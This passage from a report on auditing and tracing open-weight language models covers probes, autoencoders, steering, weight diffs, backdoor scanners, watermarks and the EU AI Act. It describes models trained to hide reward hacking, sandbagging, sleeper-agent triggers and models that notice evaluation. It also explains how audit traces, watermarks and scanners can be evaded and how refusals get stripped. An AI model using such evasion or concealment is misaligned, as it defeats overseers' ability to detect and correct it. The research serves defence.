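Even an accurate probe may reveal little about whether a model keeps its constraint. A harm probe shows that the activations contain enough information to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but not that the model acts on that information. Because a model can detect that a request is harmful and answer it anyway, the probe might still work perfectly on a copy that had lost all its refusals. Auditors can also train probes only for things they already thought to look for.

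### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to help when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. It is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, called a feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, so each token has a short list of active features. People or another language model then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. An auditor might see that the features labelled "chemical synthesis" and "fiction" are active on a request for a story, and investigate why.

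The labels can be wrong, and weak activations often don't match them. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so the auditor can't see whatever the dictionary leaves out. Smith and colleagues measured how much this matters by building harm detectors from autoencoder features. A detector that used one feature could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse than an ordinary probe on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the reconstructed activations instead of the real ones also did worse on the new jailbreaks, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harm.

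Smith and colleagues had expected the features to help on unfamiliar data, and they gave this line of research a lower priority afterwards. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that autoencoders sometimes beat simple methods on a single dataset, but that adding them to a set of simple methods gave no consistent improvement. These comparisons are a little unfair to autoencoders as auditing tools, because they all start with labelled examples of the thing to be found. Smith and colleagues did use autoencoder features to find the stray brackets in their own data, although they think simpler methods would probably have found them too.

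A newer method produces sentences instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not mention it. This matters for any test of conformity because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. The training rewards descriptions that allow good reconstruction, but this does not guarantee that they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods, and have released trained versions for popular open-weight models.

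### Steering

Probes and autoencoders only read activations. Steering changes them, which lets an auditor test whether a direction affects what the model does. The auditor computes a direction $v$, often by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another, and adds a multiple of it while the model is writing:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The output is ordinary text, which the auditor compares with the unsteered reply. If $\alpha$ is too small, steering has no effect, and if $\alpha$ is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

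A steered model's confession is poor evidence that it misbehaves. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) steered models along a direction computed from honest and dishonest replies to try to make them reveal hidden behaviours. The steered models often claimed misbehaviour they did not have, and investigators wasted time on the false leads. Steering shows how a model behaves when its activations are pushed to unusual values, so an auditor has to confirm any finding on the unmodified model.

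### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Comparison suits open-weight models especially well, because most modified copies descend from a public original. At its simplest, the auditor subtracts one table of weights from the other. If someone fine-tuned the model with a low-rank adapter and merged it, the difference is

$$W' - W = PQ,$$

so subtraction recovers the whole change, even if the person never published the adapter. With an inner width of ten, the million numbers in a thousand-by-thousand difference contain only ten independent patterns.

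It is harder to say what those numbers mean. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a surprisingly easy way to do so when the fine-tuning covers a single subject. They run both models on the same 10,000 pieces of random web text and subtract the activations at a middle layer for each of the first five tokens. Averaging over the texts gives

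$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_{j}^{\text{tuned}}(x_n) - h_{j}^{\text{base}}(x_n)\right),$$

where $j$ is the position of the token and $N$ is the number of texts. The subjects of the individual texts average out, and any constant shift caused by the fine-tuning remains. The researchers then translate the shift into the words it most resembles, and also steer the tuned model with it. They asked one model, trained on risky financial advice, for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. When they steered it with its own shift, it started talking about doubling your returns.

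The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent received the results of the comparison and had to work out what each model had been trained on. It identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases when it could ask each pair of models five questions, and in 82% when it could ask none. An agent without the comparison managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the comparison got most of the details right for only 30% of the models, and the agent without it did so for 1%.

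Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its error by always slightly favouring cakes. When they removed the shift, the tuned models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, as overfitting would imply. Two of the three models tested also got better at predicting ordinary web text.

The explanation also suggests that mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data could hide the trace. Adding one-tenth as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts no agent could reliably name even the general subject of the fine-tuning. The added text also weakened the intended training in one small Llama model, but much less so in the other two models. Broad fine-tuning, of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace even without added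 text.

Even a clear trace reflects the training data more than the model's behaviour. For the paint manufacturer's assistant, the method would probably return words such as "primer" and "drying". These would be correct but would not show that training had also removed some of the assistant's refusals.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares models one neuron at a time, without first training an autoencoder. These comparisons helped an auditor find backdoors and other hidden behaviours in fine-tuned open-weight models. Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that had been trained to unlearn hazardous computer security knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which agrees with what Deeb and Roger found by retraining. The two kinds of evidence support each other well because a mistake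 in one is unlikely to recur in the other.

### Tests with a known answer

When auditors examine a real model, nobody knows in advance what they should find, so researchers test audits by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether people who don't know what it is can find it. In the best-known example (Marks et al., 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it and to conceal that it was doing so. Of the four teams that investigated, the three with access to the weights and the training data found this objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

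The successful teams could search the training data as well as look inside the model, and a simple search for relevant documents worked well. This result is therefore weaker support for looking inside than it is often taken to be. People who download an open-weight model usually get the weights but not the data, so none of the four teams had the same access as they do.

According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was also not enough in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. A model that did this would appear safer than it is in the worst-case tests that developers use to justify releasing weights.

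AuditBench, a benchmark that Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, replaces human teams with an AI agent so that researchers can repeat the game many times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess, which gave $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

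| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turns | No | 53.2% |
| Forced openings | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a second model to generate many varied prompts. Without it, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. None of the three reads activations. A hosted service can refuse to offer these tools, but anyone with the weights can use them all. Much of the practical benefit of having the weights may therefore come from being able to question the model in unusual ways.

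Tools that use activations helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered the rate by more than three points on models trained with the stronger method, which explicitly penalised confessions. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate was 22.2%.

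An auditing agent can fail to use relevant evidence that a tool gives it. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into their code. The autoencoder highlighted features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The autoencoder's evidence did help with one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation. The agent noticed this scepticism in 1 of 16 investigations by chatting alone, in 8 with the autoencoder, and in 15 with forced openings.

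Sheshadri and colleagues used Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even at the time, and they expect better agents to get more out of the same tools. However, an auditor should expect lower success rates outside the benchmark, because AuditBench allows a generous ten guesses and its planted behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which leaves readable traces. Every model in AuditBench also has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that has none.

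### Finding backdoors

Backdoors are harder to find by questioning than most of AuditBench's behaviours, because the model acts normally until the trigger appears, and the trigger can look innocent. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes sleeper agents, models that pass standard safety tests but behave differently when the context suggests real use, for instance when their instructions mention a particular year.

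A scanner from Microsoft, *Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to reconstruct backdoor triggers from the model itself. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger for most of six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, which can take many forms. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner mainly looks for fixed triggers, and may miss triggers that depend on context or backdoors that an attacker has trained to respond only to an exact match.

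Other methods find clues to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one on a Llama-2 model that repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An auditor with such clues knows where to search but can't yet show that anything is wrong. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) has the same goal but reads the trigger from the changed weights.

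In controlled experiments on sleeper agents, probes detected with an AUROC above 99% that a model was about to misbehave. This means that a randomly chosen harmful case scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when researchers built them from general contrasts that contained no information about the trigger. But a probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears in the model's input. An auditor who never types the trigger sees only normal scores, so probes are more useful to someone who monitors the model in daily use.

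A user can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Ordinary safety training does not do this reliably, but *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites better results from a targeted form of latent adversarial training, which does not require knowing the trigger. These results are all consistent with the existence of provably undetectable backdoors, because the backdoors in the test models were all created through ordinary training.

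### How much an internal audit can establish

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that looking inside models might let developers block jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge a model has. Determining this would answer the hardest question about data filtering, which is whether a model that fails a test lacks the knowledge or withholds it.

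Neel Nanda, who worked on the Google DeepMind study of autoencoders, once held a similar view but has given it up. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda grants that a deceptive model can probably fake its words more easily than its internal processes, but argues that people who distrust behavioural tests for this reason tend not to hold interpretability to the same standard. Models represent more concepts in their activations than there are dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and every current tool makes errors in separating them. Proving that a model contains no deception is harder still, because an auditor who understood 99% of the model could not rule out deception in the remaining 1%, and nobody is near 99%. In the comments on the post, another researcher estimated that the best explanations so far account for roughly 20% to 50% of the small parts of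 a model that they address.

Nanda was writing mainly about systems far more intelligent than people, and is less pessimistic about the models that come before them. But the argument about absence also applies to today's open-weight models, because claiming that a model has kept its constraints means claiming that something is absent. The problem is worse when someone tries to evade the audit, because they can train the model so that internal detectors miss harmful behaviour.

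Nanda concludes that imperfect methods are worth combining, provided that they fail in different ways. In AuditBench, for example, one tool gave the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, a separate program that searches for misbehaviour. With the summaries, the agent recognised models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 by chatting alone. It recognised models that secretly prioritise animal welfare in 37 of 64 investigations with the summaries, compared with 60 by chatting alone. The summaries made the agent slightly worse on average, but an auditor who ran both kinds of investigation would have caught more than with either one alone.

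The two largest interpretability teams have both shifted towards practical safety work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on concrete safety problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

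Lindsey gives a reason to look inside models more often, though. Auditors have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and newer models can do more of that reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic can respond by monitoring the activations of the models it hosts, but a user running an open-weight model can leave out that monitoring as easily as an external filter.

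### When the audit helps the attacker

Knowing where a safeguard sits in a model helps both people who want to strengthen it and people who want to remove it. The researchers who found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations also developed an edit that removes most refusals. Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise used what they learned about safety-related neurons both to override a model's safety behaviour and to reinforce it.

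This is a smaller problem for closed models, because an outsider who learns which neurons matter still can't access them. With an open-weight model, the auditor, the developer and the attacker all have the same weights. An auditor can reduce the risk by publishing how often a safeguard failed and giving the internal details only to the developer, for use in its next model. But withholding those details helps little if the audit methods are public and cheap to run, because an attacker can repeat the analysis.

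### Whether an audit carries over to a modified copy

An audit covers one set of weights, so the owner of a fine-tuned copy would want to know whether the probes and features from the original model still work on it.

There is reason to expect that many old probes still work on new copies of a model. Minder and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has, and that some directions for behaviour stay the same when a raw model becomes a chat assistant. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. However, Smith and colleagues had to train their autoencoders further on real conversations to get better results on the chat version of Gemma, even though they had originally trained some of them on that version's activations. This evidence is mostly indirect, because it concerns how similar the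 models are inside rather than how many harmful cases an old probe would miss in a new copy.

A small calculation shows how a probe could fail even when the model has changed very little. Suppose that fine-tuning shifts every activation by the same amount $\delta$, as Minder and colleagues found for narrow training. The number that the probe computes before converting it to a probability becomes

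$$w \cdot (h + \delta) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot \delta.$$

Every text's score moves by $w \cdot \delta$. If harmful requests used to score about 3, harmless ones about $-3$, and the shift is $-4$, they now score about $-1$ and $-7$. A probe that raises an alarm above zero would miss all the harmful requests, even though it still scores them higher than the harmless ones. The owner could fix this by testing a few labelled requests and lowering the threshold to $-4$. Without labelled requests, the owner would see only that the alarms had stopped, and could think the harmful requests had stopped too.

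Rescaling can mislead a probe without changing the model's behaviour. In the earlier example $f(x) = uvx$, if $v$ falls from 1 to 0.1 and $u$ rises tenfold, every output stays the same, but a probe that reads the intermediate value $vx$ receives one-tenth of the original signal. A negative result from an old probe is therefore weak evidence about a modified copy. Retraining a probe takes little computation, so it makes sense to retrain it for each new version. A sparse autoencoder takes much more, which makes retraining less practical for a model with thousands of modified versions.

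### Screening ten thousand variants

Suppose that a site hosts 10,000 variants of the chemistry assistant, of which 50 contain a backdoor. It runs a scanner that detects 95% of backdoors and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean models. By the standards of the field, this would be an excellent scanner. On average, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a backdoor | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
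| Clean | 99.5 | 9,850.5 | 9,950 |
| Total | 147 | 9,853 | 10,000 |

Only $47.5 / 147$, or 32%, of the flagged models have a backdoor. The rest are false positives, even though the scanner flags only 1% of clean models, because there are 199 clean models for every backdoored one. If the site deleted every flagged model, it would remove about 100 harmless ones. A variant that passes has a 0.025% chance of containing a backdoor, twenty times lower than the 0.5% chance before the scan, but two or three backdoored models would still be on the site with a clean result.

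A second scanner, applied to the 147 flagged models, would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would flag about 45 of the backdoored models and 1 of the clean ones, so 98% of the models flagged twice would be backdoored. But both scanners might react to the same harmless oddity, such as an unusual training subject. If the second scanner repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only 48% of the models flagged twice would be backdoored. This supports Nanda's advice to combine methods that fail in different ways.

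The false-alarm rate matters most in this calculation, but researchers have measured it least well. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the formula for zero failures in $n$ trials, its true rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/13}$, or 21%. At that rate, with its measured detection rate of 88%, it would flag about 2,050 clean variants along with 44 bad ones, so 2% of its alarms would be real. If the true rate is zero, every alarm would be real. To show that the rate is below 1%, Microsoft would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm, preferably modified ones like those on the site.

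The detection rate could also fall once the site starts using the scanner, because anyone with a copy of the scanner can adjust a backdoored model until it passes and then upload it.

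## Field evidence on modified copies and how they are traced

By September 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million models, including thousands of copies that people had deliberately modified to stop refusing requests. Nobody can list every altered model, since researchers can count only published copies, and usually only those their makers have labelled.

### Counting published copies

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" and "jailbreak". By 9 September 2025, there were 8,608 matching repositories (pages that hold a model's files) under 1,303 accounts. The search terms also included "unlock", "freed" and "roleplay", which can appear in the description of a model that still has its safeguards. Sokhansanj filtered out the wrong kinds of model, such as image generators, but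 not models that matched only because of such words.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) suggests how common such mistakes are. Its similar search, covering January 2024 to early March 2026, returned 17,727 candidates, and GPT-5 rejected 30.3% of them as irrelevant. If the same share of Sokhansanj's 8,608 were irrelevant, about 6,000 would remain. But the two searches used different terms, and nobody compared GPT-5's decisions with human ones.

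Of the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs kept, 8,164 hold compressed copies of altered models, 3,471 hold the original altered models, and the rest hold merged models and datasets. The originals had 2.4 copies each on average, but one producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies in total, and other producers' models averaged fewer than two each.

Journalists' figures are harder to interpret. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 models on Hugging Face in May 2026 whose makers had edited the weights to remove refusals, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July, counting models with any of three labels, but does not explain who counted them or how, so the difference of about 500 does not measure growth. 10a Labs' monthly figures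 are better evidence because they all come from one method. Producers published about 89 new originals a month until November 2025, when a tool that automates the edit came into use, and about 338 a month afterwards.

### What tags and downloads miss

A maker who wants to avoid attention can leave the label off. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, instead used the links between models and datasets to infer which models lacked safeguards. According to 10a Labs, they identified 11,000, more than Sokhansanj found at about the same time. Some of the difference may come from unlabelled models and some from wrong inferences. Neither method would find the paint manufacturer's assistant, which lost its refusals by accident and was never shared outside the company.

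A label also doesn't prove that the refusals are gone. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and 5 unmodified ones. Counting partial compliance, the altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The unmodified average includes one poorly protected model that complied with 39%; the other four averaged about 14%. The 20 altered models were not a random sample, since Sokhansanj chose one per family and favoured large, recent models. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) tested two publicly available stripped models on requests related to terrorism, and they complied with 89% and 100%. These tests confirm that many of the labels are accurate, but a buyer or regulator can't assume that any particular label is.

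Download counts don't show how many people use a model. Someone who downloads the same model to a new cloud machine every day adds 365 downloads a year, while an office that downloads a file once and copies it to fifty laptops adds one. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads for the whole collection, with no figure for 837 repositories. A single ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million, so altered models were a small part of the site's traffic.

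Hugging Face's download counts may understate the use of compressed copies, which 10a Labs argues are what make altered models widely usable. In Sokhansanj's data, compressed copies made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, which seems to conflict with that argument. However, Hugging Face doesn't count downloads from a separate registry that many people use to get models for their home computers. Of the 1,643 applications built on altered models that 10a Labs examined, 43% mentioned that registry in their instructions, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

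Some altered models are never released for download. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) describes a company that weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and sells API access to the result without publishing the weights. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one altered model among the 529 on OpenRouter and concluded that hosting them was rare, which may no longer be true.

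### Hugging Face's rules and one removal

Hugging Face's policy prohibits content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. A model without refusals doesn't clearly break this policy. It will write malicious code if someone asks, but its maker may have wanted it for fiction, or for security research that ordinary models refuse to help with.

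Hugging Face says it can respond to a high-risk model without deleting it, by showing it less prominently, asking its owner to make it private, or requiring users to accept conditions before they download it. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* adds that the company can suspend accounts and extend its moderation to new kinds of content as the technology changes.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same maker still offered another GLM-5.3 variant with its refusals removed, behind a page of conditions. A rule based on stated purpose would explain this, but not why another maker's GLM-5.3 variant stayed up with a description saying it was built for offensive cybersecurity. Hugging Face did not answer questions about the difference. A rule based on stated purpose is also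 easy to evade, because a maker can upload the same weights under a blander name.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that such a collection is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward accepts that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but thinks offering stripped models to everyone is different. The developer of one removal tool says that removing refusals only turns a model into "an answering machine", and told NPR that a very small set of companies now decides what is acceptable. The developer argues that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, they would keep their power forever. Andrew Arditi, whose work on refusal directions made the edit possible, feels "a bit torn".

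10a Labs' figures give some support to Woodward's distinction. New applications built on altered models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. The rise began before the automated tool appeared, at about the time the home-computer registry matured. Convenience may therefore matter more than the number of altered models, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

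Removing an original does little once other people have repackaged it. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so action against a few repackagers would affect far more files than action against the same number of producers. But repackaging is largely automatic, and others could take it over. One of the three accounts later disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs writes that these copies persist elsewhere, but does not say how many. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a similar problem across sites, in which an archive of models from another platform linked to copies that people had uploaded to Hugging Face.

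### Hashes and signatures

Removing every copy of a model, or checking that a supplier has delivered the right one, requires a way to recognise it. A hash can identify only exact copies. If a user gets both the file and the hash from the same dishonest website, comparing them won't reveal that the file was altered, because the site can publish the hash of the altered file.

A digital signature lets a user check who approved a model file. The developer computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key. The user computes the hash of their own copy and checks the signature with the developer's public key, which has to come from a source the user trusts. If the check succeeds, the holder of the secret key approved this exact file.

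A modified model file no longer matches its original hash or signature. Converting a model to a compressed format changes the hash, and so does removing its refusals, so a mismatch can't show whether the change was harmless. The person who made the conversion can sign the new file, but then the user has to trust that person too. A valid signature shows who approved the file, but neither a signature nor a hash shows how the model behaves.

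### Watermarks

A watermark is a mark that the developer hides in the model so that it survives small changes. To put one in the weights, the developer picks secret random lists of numbers $r_1, \ldots, r_m$ and adjusts the weights $w$ slightly until the sign of each $r_i \cdot w$ follows a secret pattern of pluses and minuses. Given a suspect model, the developer computes the signs again and counts how many match. An unrelated model matches each sign with probability one half, so its chance of matching at least $k$ is

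$$2^{-m}\sum_{i=k}^{m}\binom{m}{i}.$$

An unrelated model matches about 128 of 256 signs. The chance that it matches 200 or more is below one in a billion billion, so 200 matches would be excellent evidence that a model descends from the marked one.

Fine-tuning that changes the weights by $\delta$ flips a sign only if $r_i \cdot \delta$ exceeds $r_i \cdot w$ in magnitude, so most signs survive light fine-tuning or rounding. But someone can break the pattern by reordering the neurons in a layer and making a matching change in the next layer. This leaves every output the same but moves the weights to new positions, so the signs match only by chance. The developer can sometimes undo this by pairing each neuron with the one it most resembles in the original.

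A developer can check for a watermark in a model's behaviour without access to the weights. Suppose the developer trains the model to give odd answers to ten secret questions, each answer drawn at random from a list of 1,000. A model that guessed at random from the same lists would get five or more right about once in four trillion attempts. The developer can put the questions to a hosted service whose operator claims the model is its own. This kind of watermark is technically a harmless backdoor, and further training can weaken it, especially if someone discovers the questions. Developers can also watermark a model's text through the software that picks each token, but people who run an open-weight model can replace that software.

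A model's watermark is separate from its refusals, so an edit that removes the refusals may leave the watermark intact. If it does, the original chemistry assistant and the edited copy would both pass a watermark check.

### Tests of shared origin

Statistical tests can reveal that two models are related even if nobody planted a mark. Training starts from random weights, so if two models are trained independently, the first neuron in a layer of one is no more likely to resemble the other's first neuron than its fiftieth. But in a fine-tuned copy, the first neuron still resembles the original's first.

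The tester measures how similar the two models are with their neurons in the given order, then shuffles one model's neurons $K$ times and measures again each time. If $s$ of the shuffles give a similarity at least as high as the given order, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + s}{1 + K}.$$

With 999 shuffles and none as similar, $p$ is 0.001. Independent models would produce a result this extreme only once in a thousand tests.

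This resemblance should survive most fine-tuning, rounding and direct edits, because they change the weights only slightly. A merged model can resemble both of its parents. Someone trying to hide the relationship can shuffle the neurons. The tester then has to match them up again and correct for the matching, which makes even unrelated models look more alike. If the suspect model is available only through an API, the tester can compare the models' answers instead. This is weaker evidence, because two models may agree because they were trained on much the same web pages or because one was trained on the other's answers.

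The test doesn't show which model came first. It also doesn't show whether a model's refusals have been removed, because a model without them is usually among the closest relatives of the model it came from.

### Family trees

Hugging Face lets uploaders say which model theirs is based on, but they may omit this or get it wrong. 10a Labs could not determine the origin of 6.3% of the repositories it examined. A site could build a more reliable record by measuring the distance between the weights of every pair of models and linking those that are close.

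For example, suppose that model O is fine-tuned to make A, and A is fine-tuned to make B. If each round moves the weights by a distance of 1 in an unrelated direction, O and A are 1 apart, as are A and B, while O and B are $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, apart. Keeping the two shortest links gives the correct chain, O–A–B. But the distances would be the same if A were the original and O and B were both fine-tuned from it, so the site also needs upload dates or a known starting point to identify the original. A merged model has several parents, which turns the tree into a network. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories would form 37 million pairs, although models with different architectures need no direct comparison.

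A family tree of models is only as robust to modification as the tests used to build it. It would help most when someone finds a backdoor, because the site could check that model's descendants first. It would also help find renamed copies of a removed model. But a descendant may have lost its ancestor's backdoor or gained one of its own, so knowing its ancestry can't replace testing it.

### Proofs of training

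A buyer who wants to know that a developer filtered the training data needs evidence of how the weights were produced. The developer can keep the data, the random numbers and a series of saved copies of the weights from training. A verifier can then repeat randomly chosen stretches of training and check that each one leads from one saved copy to the next.

If a fraction $q$ of the stretches is false and the verifier repeats $k$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

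$$1 - (1 - q)^k.$$

If 5% of the training stretches are false and the verifier repeats 60 at random, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one stretch in 10,000 is false, the same check has a 0.6% chance of catching it. Five updates made Llama-2 answer forbidden requests, so even one false stretch can be enough to change a model's behavior. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches, and a dishonest developer may be able to hide changes within that tolerance. Cryptographic proofs can avoid repeating the training, but producing them for a large model would take far more computation than the training itself.

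Such a proof shows that these weights came from these data by this procedure. It would answer one of the questions that data filtering leaves open, but only if it also covers the random numbers used in training, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that someone can hide a backdoor in them. Any later fine-tuning needs its own proof. Even a complete record doesn't show that the model is harmless, because honest training on the declared data can still produce a model that gives dangerous answers.

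### Attestation

Users of a hosted service can't hash the model themselves, because it is on the provider's server. Attestation lets a protected part of the server's processor hash it for them. The user sends a fresh random number. The processor hashes the software and weights it has loaded, then signs the hash and the user's number together with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The user checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved models. The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old answer.

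Attestation shows that the server loaded an approved model, provided that the chip has no flaw and the user's messages really go to the protected part of the server. Changing one weight breaks the match, as with a file hash. Attestation can also cover an external filter, which a company could otherwise switch off unnoticed. But the guarantee depends on which models are on the approved list. The company that sells a stripped GLM-5.3 could truthfully attest that it runs the model it advertises, and someone running a stripped model at home has no reason to attest to anything.

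### Who answers for a modified model in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it. Someone who modifies the model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give an indicative test: the modification has to use more than a third of the computation that went into training the original,

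$$C_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{orig}}.$$

A modifier who passes this limit has duties only for the modification, such as documenting it and summarising the added training data.

Removing safeguards takes far less computation than that. Training uses about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and the one-third threshold is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. Fine-tuning the model on a million tokens takes $4.8 \times 10^{16}$, five million times less than the threshold. Even 305 million tokens, as in the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, would fall short by a factor of about 16,000. Editing the weights directly to remove refusals involves no training. The test measures the computation used to make a change rather than the change's effect, so a company that spends months training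 a model on Estonian law is more likely to become a provider than someone who removes its refusals in an afternoon.

The original developer is still responsible for the model it released. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model that poses systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, even if the model is open-source. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. People will predictably remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so a serious assessment should include copies without them. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

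A company that builds a stripped model into a product may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system. These depend mainly on the product's purpose. One such duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and a product that screens job applicants brings many more. The Act's duties for users of AI systems do not apply to purely personal use. Ordinary criminal law still applies to fraud or hacking, whichever model the offender used.

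Hadley wants to impose duties on model repositories, hosting platforms and companies that run models for customers. These duties would be easier to enforce than a duty on anonymous modifiers. The largest models need more hardware than most people own, so many people who want a copy with its constraints removed will have to rent it from a company that has customer records and can refuse to serve them. But a gaming computer can run the 8-billion-parameter models that dominate Sokhansanj's collection. Hadley also wants developers to try to remove the constraints from their own models before release and publish the results. Hadley knows of no major open-weight release for which this was done, although OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss came close.

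## Field evidence and arguments on whether openness reduces misuse

Hadley treats stripped models as a danger that platforms should contain, but many supporters of open weights think openness itself reduces the danger. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, writes in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". If that is true of misuse, the loss of constraints would matter less because outside scrutiny would make up for it.

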